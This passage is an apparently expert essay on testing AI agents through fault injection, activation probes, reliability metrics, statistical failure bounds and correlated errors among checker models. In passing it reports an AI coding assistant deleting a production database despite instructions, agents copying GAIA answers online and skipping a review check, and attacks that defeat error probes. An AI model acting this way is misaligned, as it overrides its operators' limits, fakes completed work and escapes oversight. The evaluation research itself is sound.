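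A sentence such as "let me double-check" in the second half may therefore come after the choice is stable. The later reasoning can still matter, because Okcu and colleagues identified the settling point with hindsight, as the moment after which the preference happened not to change. A later check could have confirmed a choice that it might otherwise have reversed. In another test, the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, and the model's choice followed the transplanted text.

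### Testing whether a stated check matters

A tester can change an agent's written check to find out whether it affects the next action. Suppose an agent has asked to move a flight to Thursday, received a record that still shows Tuesday, and written "The record still shows Tuesday." The tester saves the run at this point, makes four versions covering every combination of Tuesday and Thursday in the record and the sentence, and continues each version many times.

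| Day in the record | Day in the sentence | Next action if it depends on the record | Next action if it depends on the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Tuesday | Reads the reservation again | Reads the reservation again |
| Tuesday | Thursday | Reads the reservation again | Reports the change |
| Thursday | Tuesday | Reports the change | Reads the reservation again |
| Thursday | Thursday | Reports the change | Reports the change |

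Ordinary runs mostly resemble the first and last rows, where the two explanations predict the same action, so only the mixed versions can distinguish them. An agent might reread the reservation in either mixed version just because the record and the sentence conflict, so the clearest result is a report without a second read. If the agent reports the change without rereading when the record shows Tuesday and the sentence says Thursday, it has relied on the sentence.

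The tester can also delete the sentence. If the agent still rereads the reservation, it didn't need that sentence, but it may have written a similar one afterwards. The tester should therefore check for a replacement or make the agent act before it can write one.

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) scores agents against an expected action that is fixed before the run and hidden from the model. The scoring ignores the model's explanation, because a grader might otherwise give an agent credit for convincingly saying it had checked something when it hadn't.

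The test requires the tester to write part of the model's reply, which the provider of a closed model may not allow. The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's response to it may not be typical.

### Whether activations contain information about an error

As a model processes text, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model is making a mistake. They usually report the probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

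Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* that probes could predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were correct, sometimes before the model had finished writing them. Using a probe to decide when to stop reasoning reduced the amount of text by 24% without making the answers worse. The models had information they could have used to stop earlier, but they kept reasoning.

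Probes can also detect faulty tool calls. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models on 750 simple tasks each. For most of the models accurate enough to analyse, the probes scored above 0.80 at most layers. The errors included arguments of the right type with the wrong value, which a format check would miss. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others, though less well.

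These were mistakes in the model's own calls. A model's internals may encode that an argument it wrote in a call is doubtful without encoding that a tool returned a false record, so the result doesn't show that a probe would catch quiet faults like false records.

A probe can also stop working when conditions change. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs and applied them to runs in which an attacker tried to mislead the agent. The probe for Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.695 in ordinary runs but 0.431 under one type of attack, where it tended to rank correct actions as more suspicious than wrong ones. A much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about each token of its tool call, scored 0.758 under the same attack. This measure scored higher than the probe in all 12 combinations of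 model and condition, but the difference was statistically reliable only for Qwen2.5-14B under that attack.

### Whether the model uses that information

The information a probe finds in a model's activations may not affect the model's next action. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and checking whether the model corrects more of its errors, but the results so far conflict.

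Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on models solving maths problems. The best-studied probe scored 0.95, although the model expressed nearly the same confidence in its wrong answers (4.55 out of 5) as in its right ones (4.87). They then tried to use the signal in four ways:

1. They weakened the pattern in the activations that the probe associated with errors. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered it by 6 points in the smaller of two models.
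2. They generated several answers and chose the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This did little better than choosing at random, and choosing the most common answer usually worked better.
3. They asked the model to try again when the probe detected a likely error, which didn't help.
4. They replaced activations from wrong solutions with activations from correct ones. This never improved accuracy, and one version reduced it to zero in the smaller model.

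Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. The second result suggests that the probe partly detects which problems are hard, which would help it predict errors across problems but not choose between answers to the same one. The fourth may show only that the intervention damaged the model. And in one test, weakening the error pattern raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, though this improvement could be chance. That model's accuracy figures in the test are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so the sample may have been as small as 15.

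In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a tighter experiment. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on number puzzles in which it could abandon a failed attempt and go back. Probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, with scores that reached about 0.94 by the end. But changing the activations in the corresponding direction didn't reliably improve its answers. In one of the best results, 5 of 256 answers changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. The interventions did change how long the model wrote and how often it went back, so they weren't just too weak. But a model this small may work differently from one that runs an agent.

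Phan and colleagues got a different result. They compared activations from runs in which a model had silently corrected an inserted mistake with activations from runs that contained no mistake. They added the average difference, which they call a critique vector, to the model's activations as it worked. On problems with inserted mistakes, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90%. When they subtracted the vector, accuracy fell to slightly above 50%.

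The two sets of findings may be compatible because the researchers looked for different things. The probes in the first two studies were trained to recognise wrong answers, while the critique vector came from models that were correcting something. The words most closely associated with the vector include "wait" and "however". Adding it may make a model more likely to treat its work as suspect, without identifying the mistake. In some tests, adding the vector also made Qwen3-4B reject more correct solutions. Warnings had the same side effect on the smaller models in *Tools Fail*.

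For an agent, this would mean that information about an error and the tendency to act on it can vary separately. Okcu and colleagues describe three moves in which their model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar failure in games, where the layers that formed the action still contained information about the hidden situation but the model didn't fully use it.

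A failed intervention is weak evidence that a model ignores the information, because the model may store it in several places or use it in a form the intervention didn't change. A successful intervention is more informative if it changes the action in the predicted direction and a random change of the same size does not. Outside researchers can run these tests only on open-weight models, and Yeats and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to closed ones.

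### When the evidence conflicts

If a fault test and the agent's stated reasoning disagree about what the agent does after that fault, the evaluator should believe the test, provided the log shows that the fault reached the agent. In Gurram's paired experiment, Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of the 175 runs with a wrong argument injected, so the argument couldn't mislead it in those runs. The model's answers were also nearly all wrong anyway, and the fault raised its error rate by only 0.6 points. An earlier version of the analysis had mistakenly concluded that the model "rejected" 95% of the injected arguments.

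Code and test results can also seem to conflict. Suppose the harness contains a check that rereads every updated reservation, but the agent still reports a change that didn't happen. The log may show that the check never ran, or that it read from the same outdated copy as the update tool. If two harnesses have different code but behave the same in every test, the tests may not have reached the part that differs. For example, a limit that stops the agent after eight identical failed calls has no effect on a run with five. In that case, the tester can use the code to choose which fault to try next.

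A probe may indicate an error just before the agent carries on as if nothing were wrong. If the probe also works on other runs with the same kind of fault, the problem is probably in how the agent responds to errors, not only in how it detects them. A tester can then alter the stated check or the activations to see whether either change makes the agent stop. If neither does, the cause remains unknown.

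Changing the agent's surroundings can help locate the cause. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose that behaviour probably comes from the model if it persists when prompts, roles and rules change, and from the surroundings if it changes with them. In Gurram's results, the cause may be both. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in the flawed harness and 93.5% when it could request tools through a separate structured format, which suggests that the harness contributed. But GPT-4o made a call in every run of the flawed harness, which suggests that the model did too. A developer could fix much of the problem by rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run. The model would still tend to answer early, though, and could fail the same way in another harness that accepts such answers.

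## Choosing which similarity matters for a decision

Evaluators usually compare two agents to make a decision, and that decision determines how alike the agents have to be. Agent A in the flight-changing example repeats about two completed updates a day. If staff can cancel each duplicate booking for $5, A's retry rule costs the airline $10 a day, and an evaluator could reasonably ignore it. If each duplicate is a non-refundable $400 ticket, the rule costs $800 a day, and the airline needs to know how any agent it buys responds to a lost reply.

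Evaluators disagree about which evidence to collect first. Some grade the result, some test behaviour under varied conditions, and some want evidence about the mechanism.

### Grading the result

Anthropic advises that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". A test that requires certain tool calls in a certain order will fail an agent that finds a valid route the designer didn't think of. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives the same advice for complex tasks. Evaluators who grade the result can also use the same test for agents with different tools and harnesses.

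Repeated runs make this approach stronger. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time, so a grader who requires three successes can detect unreliability without examining the agent's steps.

Anthropic's position is milder than the quotation suggests. In its guide, Anthropic also advises evaluators to read transcripts, and its sample test for a refund agent requires a call that verifies the customer's identity. A refund looks the same in the database whether or not the agent made that call. Google's proposed check also covers whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

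An agent can also reach a correct result the wrong way. Researchers who run Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public comparison of 15 agents, audited their tests on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants. They found many cases in which an agent went straight to an online copy of the answers. A grader who saw only the final answers would have given these agents full marks for research they hadn't done. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, the highest-scoring run on one task got past a check that the other runs handed to a person.

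### Testing behaviour under varied conditions

Cherep and colleagues describe two agents that fix a bug. One writes special cases for the inputs that currently fail, and the other finds and repairs the general fault. Both versions pass every test the developer supplied. The difference is visible in the code, for example in the size of the change and the number of special cases.

They state the general problem formally. A metric M fails to identify a property φ, such as robustness, if there are two policies with

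```
M(policy A) = M(policy B)   but   φ(policy A) ≠ φ(policy B)
```

A behavioural test is then an additional measurement, taken from the agents' trajectories, that differs whenever φ differs.

An evaluator who grades results can reasonably answer that the debugging example shows only that the original tests were too weak, because additional tests with new inputs would catch the special cases. That answer doesn't work for agents A and B in the flight example, because they produce identical results in clean runs. The evaluator has to change the conditions to tell them apart. Similarly, if Cherep and colleagues' shopping agent recommends highly rated products that customers then buy, sales alone don't show whether it considered the customers' preferences. The evaluator can find out by changing the ratings and keeping the preferences the same.

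Their definition of a behavioural test is hard to satisfy, however, because it requires the measurement to differ for every pair of agents that differ in the property, which no finite test can guarantee. Cherep and colleagues take a related warning from animal research, where failing to detect an ability doesn't prove that the animal lacks it. An agent may likewise have a fault that a test didn't detect.

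Cherep and colleagues also answer the objection that evaluators could record several metrics at once, arguing that two agents can match on a whole list of metrics and still use different strategies, and that somebody has to identify a property before turning it into a metric. A detailed list of metrics for agents now exists, so evaluators can check how much it reveals.

### Twelve measures of reliability

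*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve measures. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
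| | Mix of actions | Repeated runs use each type of action about equally often |
| | Order of actions | Repeated runs take similar steps in a similar order |
| | Resources | Cost and time vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when the request has different wording |
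| Predictability | Calibration | The agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | The agent is more confident on tasks it gets right |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | The violations that occur are mild |

Two of the formulas matter most for comparing agents under faults:

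```
outcome consistency  =  average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
fault robustness     =  min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)
```

Here *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 has an outcome consistency of 1. An agent that has a 60% chance on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of only 0.04. The first agent is easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it. (An early version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Readers noticed the error, and the team corrected it.)

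Outcome consistency isn't fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe the measures that way. An agent with an average accuracy of *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds on 16.7% of tasks scores at least 0.44. The tracker's least accurate agent has that accuracy, and its outcome consistency is 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15, because it consistently fails most tasks. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy.

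The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Wording still mattered, especially on GAIA, where some models became much less accurate when a request contained typos or casual phrasing.

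### Why nearly every agent passed the fault test

Twelve of the 15 agents in the tracker have a fault robustness of at least 0.95, and eight have a perfect 1.00. Given the design of the test, Rabanser and colleagues' conclusion that models handle technical failures gracefully is too strong.

The test software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault. According to the published pseudocode, the software makes up to three attempts to recover by itself, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so a fault reaches the agent in about 2% of calls. In a run of ten calls, the agent has a 19% chance of seeing a fault. Even an agent that failed every run with a fault would score about 0.81, which is also the lowest score in the tracker.

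About 90% of the injected faults are explicit errors such as timeouts and refused connections, so at most one call in 500 returns a quiet fault. ToolMaze showed that agents handle quiet faults worst.

The pseudocode also doesn't run the tool when a call ends in a fault, so repeating a call after a timeout is always safe in this test. Agent A's simple retry rule would therefore look sound, even though A books a second ticket when the first booking succeeds but the reply is lost.

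### Agents with equal accuracy

The tracker contains three pairs of agents with nearly equal accuracy, which makes it possible to check whether the other measures separate them.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Fault robustness | Prompt robustness | Harm severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
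| 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 27.9% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

At least in the two less accurate pairs, the agents differ in ways that accuracy alone doesn't show. With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.55 means that two runs of the same task have different outcomes about 28% of the time, compared with about 21% for a consistency of 0.67. The last two agents break rules about equally often (compliance scores of 0.84 and 0.86), but the violations by the agent with 27.6% accuracy are about twice as severe.

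The agents in the most accurate pair are harder to separate because their differences are small, and one τ-bench task out of 26 changes accuracy by almost four points. Fault robustness adds almost nothing to the difference between agents in any pair. The profile can distinguish agents with equal accuracy, but in its current form it provides little information about how they handle failed tools.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that such measurements could have given warning of real incidents. In one, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Tests with reworded instructions might have shown that the assistant did not follow this prohibition reliably. However, the researchers matched measures to incidents after the fact, so their analysis shows that the measures are relevant but doesn't show that anyone would have predicted the deletion.

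All of this would become unnecessary if agents improved until they were always right, because they would then also be consistent and robust. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Very accurate agents raise another problem, because their remaining failures are too rare to find by testing.

### How many runs can rule out a rare failure

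Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and a tester sees no failure in *n* independent runs. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)^n. The largest value of *p* that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05    which gives    p ≈ 3 / n
```

After 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

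These numbers hold only if the test runs resemble real use and the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The developer also can't change the agent during the test, because a new model or prompt may change the failure rate.

Fault injection can require far fewer runs if the tester knows what triggers the failure. Suppose a double booking can happen only after a lost reply, and the airline's system loses one reply in 500 bookings. To keep double bookings below 1 in 10,000, the agent has to mishandle fewer than 5% of lost replies. The tester can show this with 59 runs that each contain a lost reply, if the agent handles all of them correctly. But this test doesn't rule out double bookings from causes the tester didn't think of.

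Shortcuts of this kind are not enough for the most demanding targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same formula, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in the early 1990s and concluded that no practical amount of testing can measure failure rates that low.

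Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. They asked how much confidence a record without failures justifies for the future. If a tester starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely, then after *n* runs without a failure, the chance that the next *m* runs also succeed is

```
(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)
```

For *m* = *n*, this is about one half, so an agent that has handled a million bookings without a serious failure has only about an even chance of handling the next million without one, unless the tester has other reasons for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence, such as proofs, a good development process and experience with similar systems, helps but can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

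### Evidence about mechanism where tests run out

The best argument for examining the mechanism is that it can cover cases nobody has tested. Suppose every refund passes through a few lines of harness code that reject any amount above $100. An evaluator who has read the code and confirmed that the agent can't issue refunds any other way knows that it can't refund $5,000, whatever the model writes. Testing the model alone would take thousands of runs to give a weaker assurance. Rabanser and colleagues suggest research on this approach, which surrounds an unverifiable model with small components that people can verify.

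Results and behaviour still matter, because the code enforces only the conditions it checks. A $100 limit per refund doesn't stop the agent from issuing fifty refunds of $100 or sending the money to the wrong customer. An evaluator also has to test that the limit works in the running system, for instance by requesting refunds of $100 and $101.

The argument is much weaker when the mechanism is inside the model. Cherep and colleagues consider research on such mechanisms complementary to their own, but note that its findings are hard to use to predict behaviour in new settings. The experiments on probes support this point, since a probe that worked in ordinary runs failed under one type of attack. For a rare and severe failure, an evaluator currently has better reason to trust a limit in the harness than a reading of the model's activations.

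### When two agents should differ

Organisations sometimes use a second agent to check the first. In that case similarity is a weakness, because a checker that makes the same mistakes will approve them. The chance that two checkers both miss a bad booking depends on how closely their mistakes are related:

```
P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)
```

Here *p* is the chance that each one misses a bad booking, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 1% of bad bookings, both miss 1 in 10,000 when the misses are independent and about 1 in 200 when the correlation is 0.5.

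Programs written separately don't necessarily fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, six versions never failed and most of the others failed rarely. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Some inputs were harder, and different programmers got them wrong. Butler and Finelli used this problem to argue that redundancy can't replace testing, since showing that two programs fail independently would take an impractical number of tests.

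Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also shared many mistakes with accurate models from other companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because two models that are both right would then count as sharing a mistake.

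Kim and colleagues also tested models as graders of other models. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. It also underrates more accurate models, because it can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. A company that uses its best model to check a cheaper one from the same family may therefore overestimate the cheaper model's accuracy.

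More recent work supports this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Shared mistakes explain only part of the gap between the vote and the best model, because a vote that includes weaker models can be less accurate than the best one even when their errors are independent.

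These figures come from questions and forecasts, and none measures how agents respond to faulty tools. In a more direct test by He and colleagues, all five models, from three companies, accepted a return date earlier than the outbound flight in every run analysed. A second agent with the same habits would have approved all of those bookings. An agent whose only job was to check the dates might have done better, and one line of code comparing the two dates would have caught every error.

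The best checker for an agent may therefore be a simple program or a person rather than another capable model. Where possible, the checker should also get its data from a different source from the agent.

An evaluator needs to know how often the checker fails when the agent does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure for models that answer questions. It is the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number where at least one is wrong. If two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong and share 6 wrong answers, the measure is 6/14, or 43%. To test a checker, the evaluator can collect the agent's known mistakes and count how many the checker approves. A checker that catches all of 100 mistakes may still miss up to 3% of similar ones.

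### Matching the evidence to the decision

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring agents to be more reliable the more they act alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work and discards the failures. Without review, every failure reaches a customer. Whether anyone can undo the damage matters just as much, because a reviewer who sees a payment only after it has left the account can do little about it.

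Replacing the model inside a working agent raises a separate difficulty, because the developer wants to show that nothing important has changed. A small test that finds no difference doesn't show this. Suppose the old and new versions both succeed 95% of the time, and the developer wants to rule out a drop of five points or more. With a 5% chance of wrongly approving a version that is five points worse, and an 80% chance of approving one that is equally good, the number of runs for each version is

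```
n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05²  ≈  235
```

Twelve runs were enough to detect a difference between 80% and 20%, but would be far too few here. The developer should also compare results task by task, since the new version could have the same total but fail on the tasks customers use most. The order of the tool calls usually doesn't need to match, unless an auditor or another program depends on it.

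The table gives a starting point for five common decisions. An evaluator may need more than one row, for example when replacing the model in an agent that makes payments.

| Decision | Similarity required | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Use an agent for a reversible task that a person reviews | Same outcomes in normal use | Repeated clean runs on typical tasks, with a check that the agent reports failures honestly |
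| Let an agent make an irreversible write, such as a payment | Same responses to faults that affect the write | Injected lost replies, delayed effects and false "success" messages, plus the harness code for retries and idempotency keys |
| Replace the model in a working agent | Same outcomes and same responses to the faults the agent meets in use, within a stated margin | Old and new versions on the same tasks in the same harness, with and without faults, including replays of real failures |
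| Add a second checker | Different mistakes, from a different mechanism and source of data | The share of the agent's known mistakes that the checker approves |
| Prevent a rare but severe failure | The same enforced limit, whatever the model does | Code that blocks the action, proof that no other route exists, and tests of the limit in the running system |
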